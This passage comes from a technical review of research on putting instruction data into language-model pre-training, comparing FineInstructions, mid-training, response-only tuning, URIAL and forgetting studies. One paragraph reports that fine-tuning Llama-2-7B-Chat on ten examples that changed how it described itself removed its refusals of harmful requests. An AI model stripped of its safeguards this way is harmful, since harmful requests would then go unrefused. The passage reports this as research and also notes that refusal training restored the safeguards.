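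This explanation fits biomedicine better than finance. All five biomedical scores were higher with chained exercises than with raw text, by 1.0 to 4.8 points. In finance, most of the gain came from ConvFinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, where the score with no worked examples in the prompt rose from 62.9 to 74.6. The synthesiser's training data included ConvFinQA, so the exercises may have resembled that test unusually closely.

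Training on the chained exercises still lowered the model's score on questions from the American medical licensing exam, from 40.6 to 38.0, though training on raw text lowered it further, to 35.5. Some of the exercises were also wrong. GPT-4 judged 86.2% of the sampled biomedical answers and 69.8% of the financial ones to be accurate. GPT-4 also sorted the sampled exercises by kind of task, and found 49 kinds in those from general web text but only 26 in those from medical abstracts. This suggests that abstracts support fewer kinds of task, even when a model is free to invent them.

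### Templates from real questions

*Instruction Pre-Training* adds exercises to documents, whereas *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) replaces the documents with instructions and answers, and trains a model from scratch only on these.

The team started with about 21.5 million requests that people had typed into chatbots, search engines and forums, along with some existing instruction collections. They removed harmful requests and any that overlapped with common benchmarks. A small language model then turned the remaining 18 million or so into templates by replacing specific details with descriptions. For example, "What effects does diabetes have?" would become a question about the effects of "a medical or psychological condition". The model also described the kind of document that could answer each template.

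To match templates with documents, an embedding model turns the documents and these descriptions into lists of numbers, which should be similar when the two fit together. A single list for a long document would blur its different parts, so the system also makes five local ones. Each is a weighted average over the document's tokens, with weights proportional to

exp( − ½ ((t − cₖ) / 0.05T)² ), where cₖ = kT/6

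Here T is the document's length in tokens, t is a token's position, and k runs from 1 to 5. In a document of 1,200 tokens, the averages centre on tokens 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, and most of the weight lies within 60 tokens of each centre. A template becomes a candidate if its similarity to the whole document or one of its parts exceeds 0.865. The system then samples six templates, with a mix of short and long ones similar to that in people's requests to chatbots.

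Another small model fills in each template and finds an answer in the document. It may add a few words or rephrase slightly, but at least 80% of the answer must be excerpted from the document. To save compute, the model writes only the beginning and end of a long excerpt, and a program copies the text between them. If the template doesn't suit the document, the model can return nothing.

One of the paper's examples starts from a mailing-list argument about how often people with diabetes should floss. The pipeline turns it into the question "what effects does diabetes have?" and an answer about gum disease, dry mouth and tooth decay. The answer copies the original post so closely that it keeps a spelling mistake.

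Finally, a judge model scores each pair from 1 to 5, and the pipeline discards those below 4. For the experiments, the team kept only as many pairs as would fit within the length of the source document, an average of about three per document.

### The comparison at equal token counts

Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on two corpora, with four passes over the 23-billion-token corpus and one pass over the 300-billion-token corpus. They compared FineInstructions with the original documents and with other ways of rewriting them.

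One alternative is rephrasing, which changes how a document is written but doesn't necessarily give the reader a different task. WRAP, a well-known version, has a language model rewrite web pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) treats two styles separately, polished prose like Wikipedia's and conversational questions and answers. Nemotron-CC, a dataset from Nvidia, mixes several styles. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) lists the dataset's five prompts, which are for varied questions and answers, textbook-like passages, condensed versions, Wikipedia-style paraphrases and lists of facts. Patel's team tested the full Nemotron-CC mixture and, separately, only its questions and answers.

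The main test, MixEval, uses questions from academic benchmarks, and a language model checks the written answers against a reference. MT-Bench-101 uses more open-ended requests, and the answers are scored out of 10. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the FineInstructions model's answers on AlpacaEval.

| Corpus | Training text | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions preferred |
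|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens | Raw text | 17.8 | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| | Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8 | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| | FineInstructions | 31.7 | 2.8 | – |
| 300 billion tokens | Raw text | 24.0 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| | Rephrased text (WRAP) | 22.8 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| | Questions and answers | 27.1 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| | Full Nemotron-CC mixture | 24.5 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| | FineInstructions | 33.0 | 3.9 | – |

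Rephrasing the documents slightly lowered the MixEval score, while rewriting them as questions and answers raised it by 3.1 points. A language model rewrote the text in both cases, so cleaner prose alone does not explain the gain, and the format probably matters.

On MixEval, the FineInstructions model trained on the smaller corpus beat the raw-text model trained on the larger one, with less than a third as many training tokens. It scored lower on MT-Bench-101, at 2.8 against 3.5. The two corpora also differ in quality, but the instruction format seems to make up for a smaller corpus more on exam-like questions than on open requests.

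The advantage of FineInstructions over raw text on open requests shrinks as models grow. Judges preferred FineInstructions 65.1% of the time at 300 million parameters and 59.0% at 7 billion. At 7 billion, the raw-text model scored slightly higher on MT-Bench-101 (4.4 vs. 4.3), but FineInstructions led by 9.6 points on MixEval.

Scores on the separate parts of MixEval suggest what the rewriting changed. These are for the 1.8-billion-parameter models and the larger corpus:

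| Test | What the model has to do | Raw text | Questions and answers | FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | recall a fact | 20.4 | 23.0 | 20.9 |
| DROP | work out an answer from a passage | 13.6 | 19.9 | 38.0 |
| MMLU | choose among options | 28.0 | 33.5 | 45.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | choose among options | 22.8 | 29.7 | 39.1 |

The raw-text model recalled quiz facts about as well as the FineInstructions model. It did worse on tasks that required using a passage or a list of options in the prompt, and it scored little better than chance on MMLU. With the smaller corpus, however, FineInstructions also raised the TriviaQA score from 3.2 to 13.2, so rewriting documents as instructions may help with recall when text is scarce.

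The DROP result is odd because the question-and-answer data, like DROP, places questions after the document they refer to, whereas FineInstructions pairs come without their source document. If practising a layout were all that mattered, the question-and-answer model should have scored higher.

### Whether varied templates explain the gain

Patel and colleagues suggest that FineInstructions did better than the other synthetic data because its requests are more diverse. Results from the question-and-answer model offer some support. It beat the raw-text model on MixEval, but on AlpacaEval it lost to the FineInstructions model 76.1% of the time, while the raw-text model lost 63.6% of the time. Training on many similar questions may prepare a model for exams without helping it respond to other requests.

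The number of templates overstates the variety of tasks, though. The pipeline used 4.3 million templates to make about 1.08 billion instructions, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of them. But about half the instructions came from a collection of search-engine questions, and another 27% came from questions on Reddit. By the team's automatic classification, only 6.42% ask the model to carry out a task, such as writing a critique, rather than answer a question. Most of the variety therefore seems to be in subject and wording.

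More documents would add new templates only slowly. The team found that the number of templates used, y, grows with the number of documents, x, roughly as

y = 16,891 × x^0.24

Since 2^0.24 is about 1.18, doubling the documents adds only about 18% more templates.

The pipelines also differ in ways unrelated to variety. A FineInstructions pair makes sense without its source document, like most test prompts, whereas the other methods' data includes questions such as "What club does Helen like?" that make sense only with the document. FineInstructions also drops menus, footers and other page text that doesn't help answer a question, so more of its training tokens are useful.

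The team tested only one part separately, the judge model used for filtering. On the larger corpus, filtering barely changed the MixEval score (33.3 without it and 33.0 with it), so it can't explain the gain there. It mattered much more on AlpacaEval, where FineInstructions beat raw text 63.6% of the time with filtering and 54.9% without it. Even without filtering, FineInstructions beat the question-and-answer model 68.7% of the time, so variety may also have an effect.

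A direct test would be to build datasets from the same documents with 1,000, 100,000 and 4 million templates, keeping the kind of answers and the filter the same. Until someone runs this test, template variety is a plausible but unproven explanation.

Another weakness of the comparison with raw text is that every test was a question or request, and the raw-text models had no instruction tuning. They also had to respond to the labels "Instruction:" and "Answer:", which the FineInstructions model had seen throughout training. Almost every developer tunes a model before releasing it, so it would be more useful to compare models given the same tuning after pre-training, but Patel and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

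### Instruction data before the same later tuning

Base-model scores can rise sharply when developers add a little instruction data towards the end of pre-training. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a 1.9-billion-parameter model at Bilibili, a Chinese video site. The runs started from the same checkpoint and differed only in whether instructions made up 7% of the final-phase data.

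| Final phase | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HellaSwag (everyday scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 43.75 | 42.75 | 12.81 | 63.21 |
| With 7% instructions | 51.21 | 59.57 | 28.89 | 57.80 |

Li and colleagues treat these gains as inflated benchmark scores rather than evidence of a better model. That may be too harsh, because a model that answers more mathematics problems correctly is more useful as it stands. But if brief instruction tuning would have produced the same improvement, the earlier data made no lasting difference. The team compared the two versions only as base models. Other researchers could test this by tuning a similar pair that the team released.

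*MixtureVitae* (2025) leaves the same question open. Removing instruction and reasoning data from a 100-billion-token pre-training mixture cut the GSM8K score from 47% to 3%, while removing web text cut it only to 41%. The instruction and reasoning data included a lot of mathematics, so removing it took away relevant content along with the format.

Experiments that give models the same later tuning have mixed results. Cheng and colleagues tuned their two 500-million-parameter models on the same instruction collection. Both started near chance on MMLU, but the one pre-trained with exercises soon scored higher and kept improving. As the team suggests, the similarity between the exercises and the tuning data may have helped. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) likewise reports that models need less instruction tuning later if instructions make up about 1% of the training samples midway through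 training.

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) found almost no effect from instructions. They pre-trained models on 128 billion tokens of web text, replaced part of it with other data midway, and then fine-tuned all the models in the same way on one of four datasets. The table gives the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning, where lower is better.

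| Data added midway | Python code | GSM8K | LIMA (general instructions) | SciQ (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.858 |
| 20% code | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 | 1.873 |
| 12% mathematics | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 | 1.876 |
| 5% FLAN instructions | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.856 |

Adding code helped with code and adding mathematics helped with mathematics, but adding FLAN instructions did not help even with LIMA's instructions. The team could predict much of the benefit from how closely the added data matched the fine-tuning data in token frequency. This measure ignores token order, so it mostly reflects subject and vocabulary. The result is evidence against the idea that the instruction format has a lasting effect of its own.

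This evidence is not decisive, however. To avoid repeating data, the team introduced the instructions about two-thirds of the way through training, much later than the code. In a separate experiment with code, they found that a model could benefit from a high share of specialised data early in training, but that a small share worked better later on. They also measured loss, which was a poor guide to prompting performance in the Korean experiments.

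Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, report the strongest evidence for introducing such data during pre-training. They pre-trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. For some models, 20% of the data was questions and worked answers, mainly in mathematics, code and science, while the others had none. They then tuned every model on the same set of long, carefully selected solutions. The average scores before and after tuning come from different tests.

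| Question-and-answer data in pre-training | Average before tuning | Average after tuning | IFEval after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 | 30.59 |
| Small, high-quality set | 54.98 | 37.33 | 34.06 |
| Large, varied set | 64.09 | 46.70 | 46.79 |
| Both sets | 64.07 | 50.95 | 49.82 |

The advantage remained after tuning, and the baseline still scored below the weakest of the other models when given twice as much tuning data. Adding the small set to the large one made no difference before tuning but raised the score by more than four points afterward. Comparing only base models can therefore miss a benefit as well as exaggerate one.

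Akter and colleagues conclude that pre-training benefits most from diverse data and later tuning from high-quality data. But the sets differ in size as well as diversity. The large set has 336 billion tokens, enough to fill a fifth of a trillion-token run without repetition. The small set has 1.2 million examples, which would need to average about 167,000 tokens each to do the same, so the model presumably saw them many times.

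These data add new content as well as a new format, so the baseline had less practice with the mathematics and code in the tests. The IFEval results are more relevant to instruction following because they depend less on such knowledge. On IFEval, the models with early question-and-answer data led the baseline by an average of 13 points after tuning on the small set, but the paper's averages imply a lead of only about five points when the tuning data were large and varied. Varied instructions late in training can apparently make up for much of the lack of early question-and-answer data.

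Including instructions in pre-training may have another benefit, which appears only after further training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on web text, tuned them on a second dataset and then fine-tuned them on a third. For some models, they also mixed part of the second dataset into pre-training.

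In the most controlled version, the second dataset was about music and the third about chemistry. Models with and without music data in pre-training reached nearly the same loss on music after tuning, but those with it had forgotten less after the chemistry training. When the team fixed the total amount of music data, using it all in the tuning stage gave the best result immediately after that stage, but moving some of it into pre-training gave a better result after the chemistry stage. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also recommends including specialist data as early as possible, although its argument is based on performance in the specialist domain.

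Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified linear network, which learns a feature only if its strength in the training data exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature has strength β in the second dataset and none in ordinary text. If the second dataset makes up a share α of the mix, the feature's strength is αβ. With a threshold of 0.1 and a β of 5, for example, a share of just over 2% is enough. Later training on text that doesn't use this feature leaves it intact. Without the early data, the network must adapt features it also uses for other text, and later training can overwrite them.

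They found the same benefit when the second dataset was FLAN and the third was chemistry text, a sequence much like instruction-tuning a general model and then specialising it. When some FLAN data was mixed into pre-training, the model forgot less about instructions for a given loss on chemistry. This suggests that earlier training affects how much narrow text damages a model's instruction following. The largest model had only 1 billion parameters, and the team measured loss instead of written answers, so it is unclear how much of this benefit a user would notice.

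## Whether the ability is missing or only not called up

A model that answers a prompt badly may be unable to do the task, or it may be able to do it but treat the prompt as something other than an instruction. A base model that can translate into French might respond to "Translate this sentence into French" by writing a second exercise, so a low score on such a prompt is weak evidence about what the model learned. This possibility is the strongest objection to the claim that training on narrow text leaves a model unable to follow instructions.

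A simple formula separates the two possibilities. Let x be the prompt, y the right response and t a task that the model might take the prompt to set:

p(y | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) p(y | x, t)

A model's score on a task can be treated as how often it identifies the intended task multiplied by how well it then performs that task. Suppose a model treats a prompt as a request for translation 80% of the time and then translates correctly 90% of the time, for a score of 72%. If further training on medical abstracts cuts the 80% to 10%, the score falls to 9%, although the model translates as well as before. Real models don't store tasks as separate items, so the formula is only an aid to thinking about the problem.

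Some earlier results fit this objection. Cheng's medical model did worse when prompted but better after fine-tuning, and talkie recalled far more history after tuning than before. But fine-tuning can also teach a model an ability it lacked. Better evidence comes from changes that give a model little or no information about how to follow instructions.

### Training on responses alone

Ordinary instruction tuning minimises −log p(response | instruction). In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the instruction with an empty string and trained base models on only the 1,030 responses in the LIMA dataset. A judge then compared each model's answers to AlpacaEval requests with those of a copy of the same base model tuned on the full instruction-response pairs. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

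After training on responses alone, Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for its base model, and OLMo-7B won 43.7%, compared with 4.7%. Slightly under 10% of the LIMA responses begin by rephrasing the request, which might have taught the models how requests map to responses, but OLMo-7B still won 43.3% of the time with most of these openings removed. Llama-2-7B still won 41.8% of the time with the labels "user" and "assistant" replaced by the letters A and B.

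Hewitt and colleagues suggest that base models already link instructions to suitable responses but give all such responses too low a probability to write them. To check this, they tested whether a model prefers the response that belongs to an instruction over one that belongs to another instruction:

p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

This held for 80.4% of pairs in the base Llama model and 77.4% after instruction tuning. OLMo also scored about the same before and after tuning. But the test is fairly easy, because an answer about tiramisu shares words with a request for a tiramisu recipe, and a model could use that overlap without recognising the request as an instruction. A harder test would use two instructions about the same passage, one to summarise it and one to translate it.

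An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained four newer models on only the responses from three datasets. Human raters accepted 84% of the answers from Gemma-2-2B and 90% of those from Gemma-2-9B. These two models won 38% and 40% of the time against copies tuned on full instruction-response pairs.

Leaving out the instructions did more harm on requests with several detailed requirements. On InFoBench, which checks each requirement separately, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after training on instruction-response pairs and 69% after training on responses alone. When a prompt asked for exam questions with keywords in brackets after each one, the model trained on responses alone put the keywords first. An and colleagues found that their Llama model solved 43.6% of the GSM8K problems after training on responses alone, 51.0% after training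 on pairs and 55.7% with no tuning. A model evidently learns something from the pairs, but it can respond sensibly to most requests without them.

### Narrow tasks and hand-written rules

Training on responses alone still shows a model what a good answer looks like. Hewitt's team therefore also trained models on one kind of task at a time, with at most 1,000 examples. In a final experiment, they changed the output probabilities by rule, without any training. The table gives win rates against the same instruction-tuned models as before.

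| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses to many kinds of request | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems with solutions | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems written from a title | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes written from a title | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

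When asked how the American states got their names, the model trained on poems explained it in prose. The model trained on mathematics gave ordinary answers to most requests, but often ended them with four hash marks and a number, as in its training data. The exception was the model trained on chess, which wrote chess games whatever the request. Hewitt and colleagues think this may be because nearly all chess games start with one of a few moves.

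These results seem to conflict with the Sokoban experiments, where training on one fixed prompt left a model unable to follow new names for the moves. The results may differ because the Sokoban tests closely resembled the training data, changing only a detail of a familiar prompt, whereas a question about state names looks nothing like a request for a poem. Hewitt's team found that the mathematics model kept to its training style when a request resembled a mathematics problem. Narrow tuning can therefore keep a model from adapting its responses to prompts like those it was trained on, while making it more responsive to other prompts.

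The rules work by adjusting the base model's probability for each possible next token w after the text x:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) × exp(r(w, x))

Here r is the sum of the scores the rules give to w. A score of −3, for example, multiplies a token's probability by about 0.05 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. One rule makes the end of the answer more likely as the answer gets longer. Another penalises tokens the answer already contains. The last changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For instance, it makes "I" and "We" less likely because base models often began mistaken refusals with them.

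The win rate fell from 24.4% to 10.4% without the rule for ending answers, to 14.3% without the penalty on repetition, and to 16.3% without the changes to the 15 tokens. Some of what looks like an inability to follow instructions is therefore a tendency to ramble, repeat and refuse. The researchers adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of requests. Even with the rules, Llama was not a good assistant, and the researchers consider only one of the three sample answers they print really good.

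### A fixed prompt and no training

A prompt can have a similar effect. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, wrote a prompt called URIAL, which consists of general instructions to an assistant and three worked examples. It is 1,011 tokens long and is the same for every request. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

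| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Tuned version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B, compressed | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Three examples can hardly teach a model the knowledge it needs for 1,000 varied requests, but they can show it what kind of text to write. The style of the examples mattered a great deal. URIAL's examples copy ChatGPT's friendly openings, numbered lists and closing summaries, whereas ordinary worked examples raised Llama-2-7B's average less, to 3.18. Nearly a third of Llama-2-7B's gain with URIAL came from safety, which rose from 1.57 to 4.29. Helpfulness rose less, from 3.05 to 4.22. The averages therefore reflect both how well a model follows a request and how much it sounds like an assistant. Lin and colleagues also say that coding, mathematics and agent work may still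 require tuning.

To see what tuning changes, "The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" took answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat and checked, one token at a time, what the base model would have written next. The two models had the same first choice for 77.7% of tokens, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three for 92.2%. The biggest differences were mostly in words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", and the differences were larger near the start of an answer.

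This comparison makes the base model look better than it is, because the base model always continues from text that the chat model has already written. An opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" already makes it clear that the next words should answer the question rather than ask another one. Hewitt and colleagues make a related point by analogy with chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other 5% to change could be very hard.

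There is also evidence that tuning adds more than style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the superficial part of what tuning teaches and adds only that part to a base model. This was enough for safety, but the model still fell short of the fully tuned one on mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

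"Missing" and "not called up" may in any case be two ends of a scale. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information someone must add to a model before it does a task well. They define this as the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of at least δ on task T when it can use the model's weights θ:

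C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The program includes any prompt, training examples or extra weights it needs. It is short if it needs only a prompt like URIAL and long if it needs a large instruction collection. No one can compute the minimum length, so the team reports the shortest programs it found, which give an upper limit on it.

The tasks covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, and programs of at most 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some of them. Getting the best scores from models that had only been pre-trained typically required programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Later tuning cut this size by several orders of magnitude. A base model can therefore have an ability in the sense that some program brings it out, even though that program is far too long to type as a prompt.

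### What narrow fine-tuning hides

Other researchers take a model that can do a task, train it on something narrow, and then check how much of the original ability is left. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned mT5, a Google model with 13 billion parameters, on the single task of answering "True" or "False" depending on whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 steps, it also answered "True" or "False" to 90% of quiz questions, even though the prompt included a worked example. After 500 steps, it did the same more than 99% of the time when asked to translate into German.

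To find out when this happens, they shuffled the labels in the training data, which kept the two permitted answers but removed their connection to the sentences. At the start of training, the shuffled data pushed the weights in almost the same direction as the real data, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 steps, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2. The model evidently learned to write "True" or "False" before it learned which one was correct.

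Their remedy, ProMoT, first freezes the model and trains only a soft prompt, a short list of adjustable numbers placed before the input. This prompt is meant to learn the answer format. They then freeze the prompt, train the model with it attached, and remove it for other tasks.

| Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false task used in training | 47.65 | 92.06 | 92.78 |
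| TriviaQA, one example | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| Summarising news, one example | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |
| English to German, four examples | 8.83 | 0.00 | 3.69 |

ProMoT needed no data from the other tasks. When the researchers trained the soft prompt and the model at the same time, the TriviaQA score still collapsed to 0.75, so the separate first stage was essential. But because ProMoT prevents the loss instead of reversing it, the table can't show whether the ordinary fine-tuned model could still have answered quiz questions with a better prompt.

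In another experiment in the same paper, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way on both the true-or-false task and translation from English into French. It then scored 15.76 on TriviaQA, close to its original 17.58, but still did badly at summarising (0.44) and at translating into German (0.88). The added diversity in output format protected some abilities but not all.

The two-factor formula suggests that changing the prompt can also reverse a loss, by helping the model infer the intended task correctly. Kotha and colleagues proposed this account of forgetting in 2023, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Such recovery is especially good evidence that the ability survived, because it requires no further training.

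Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested recovery under tighter control. They trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions about those people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Both sets of questions had much the same format, so a change of format cannot be the only cause of such a loss.

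To check whether the facts had survived, the team retrained the model for one pass on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was 96%, even at the end of the last stage. The retraining questions did not contain the facts in the test, so those facts must still have been in the weights. This is strong evidence, but the recovery required questions about some 50,000 people. Mixing 20% of the old questions into the last stage kept accuracy at 77%. Freezing the model's lower layers required no old data and kept accuracy at 44%, compared with 11% for ordinary training.

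Zheng and colleagues also report a recovery that took much less training. Ten examples that changed how Llama-2-7B-Chat described itself made it stop refusing harmful requests, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals raised the score to about 99%. This is less convincing than the biography result, because a model that refused every request would also score 100%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that such losses are easy to reverse because they mostly affect the first few tokens of an answer, where Lin's team also found the largest differences between base and tuned models.

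In an experiment by Palit's team, a model regained some of its lost ability without any old data. They trained the model on two sets of facts, A and B, and then on new facts whose answers were like those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the new answers resembled those in both sets, recall of A and B declined slowly without collapsing.

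Palit and colleagues explain this with a small model of memory. Each fact's subject has an internal representation made up of a part μ that all facts share and a part e of its own:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

When the new facts all push the model towards the same kind of answer, training moves the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. The old facts remain distinct from one another, but the model becomes more likely to give the new kind of answer for all of them. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shared shift interferes. Further training reverses it because a normalisation step keeps the representations at a fixed size. Meanwhile, smaller changes to the representations of individual facts accumulate and cause the lasting loss. Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse in the transformer tested.

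A single run can therefore hide some knowledge and erase other knowledge, and the two effects can't be distinguished by a test score at one point in training. Narrow data may be particularly likely to hide knowledge because its outputs are so similar. However, these experiments concern facts, and Palit's team did not test whether instruction-following ability behaves the same way.

Cheng's medical model plausibly kept some of the ability it seemed to lose, particularly on the duplicate-question test, where it almost stopped answering "yes". One could test this by training both the original LLaMA and the medical version on the same 1,000 general responses, without the requests. If the medical version caught up with the original, the medical training had mostly hidden its ability to follow instructions, but if it stayed behind, some of that ability was probably gone.

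### A model that never saw broad text

All the successful elicitation tests started from models trained on broad web text (Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo), which contains forum threads, FAQ pages and, in recent crawls, chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues say their results would be less surprising if developers had included instruction data in pre-training. They could not rule this out for Llama-2, and they used OLMo partly because its developers had not intentionally included any. An and colleagues suggest that models may learn how instructions and responses go together from question-and-answer threads on Stack Exchange. If so, these tests support the idea that input-output patterns in pre-training matter. The tests show that instruction tuning can be brief after broad pre-training, but they do not show that pre-training on a narrow corpus, such as court opinions, would have been enough.

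The two sides should disagree about a large model trained only on medical abstracts.

| Test | If almost any text teaches the ability | If the model needs broad text |
|---|---|---|
| Training on general responses alone | Answers nearly as good as a web-trained model's, at least on medical requests | Much worse answers |
| A fixed prompt with three examples | A large improvement | Little improvement |
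| Matching responses to different requests about one passage | Well above 50% | Close to 50% |
| Shortest program that gives good results | About as long as for a web-trained model | Much longer |

The comparison must be with a web-trained model of similar size and the same tuning. Hewitt's win rates compare two versions of one base model, so each would win about half the time even if both were equally bad. The requests should also be about medicine, because we can't expect a model that has never read a recipe to write one.

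The Korean experiment is the closest existing test of the second row, and it favours the need for broad text. Labelled headlines in the prompt helped the models trained on blogs or on the full mixture but harmed the equally large news model. The news model recovered after fine-tuning, which also partly supports the objection, because its poor results with prompting did not mean that it had learned little. However, sorting headlines is a much simpler task than following an unfamiliar request.

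Historical models are larger and never saw the web, but their corpora cover many subjects. TypewriterLM learned to write the instructions for its own larger tuning set from only about 1,000 examples. This suggests that it had already learned something from old books about how requests and responses fit together, although a filter removed an unknown number of failures. Its ability to follow instructions remained limited. On the IFEval prompts that Luo and colleagues kept, even the tuned talkie followed only 22.6% of the individual instructions under strict scoring.

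Talkie did better on requests that suited its corpus. Underwood and colleagues found that the tuned version outperformed GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting. Knowledge of the period presumably helped, but talkie also had to respond to a request. It had been tuned extensively with Claude as a judge, so the result doesn't show that a little tuning would have been enough.

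Comparing talkie with the web-trained twin that Levine and colleagues built would be a stricter test if both were tuned on responses alone instead of instruction-response pairs. The historical responses that Luo's team collected would suit this well. If the two models then did about equally well, that would show that forums and FAQ pages are not necessary, but not whether a single field's abstracts are enough.
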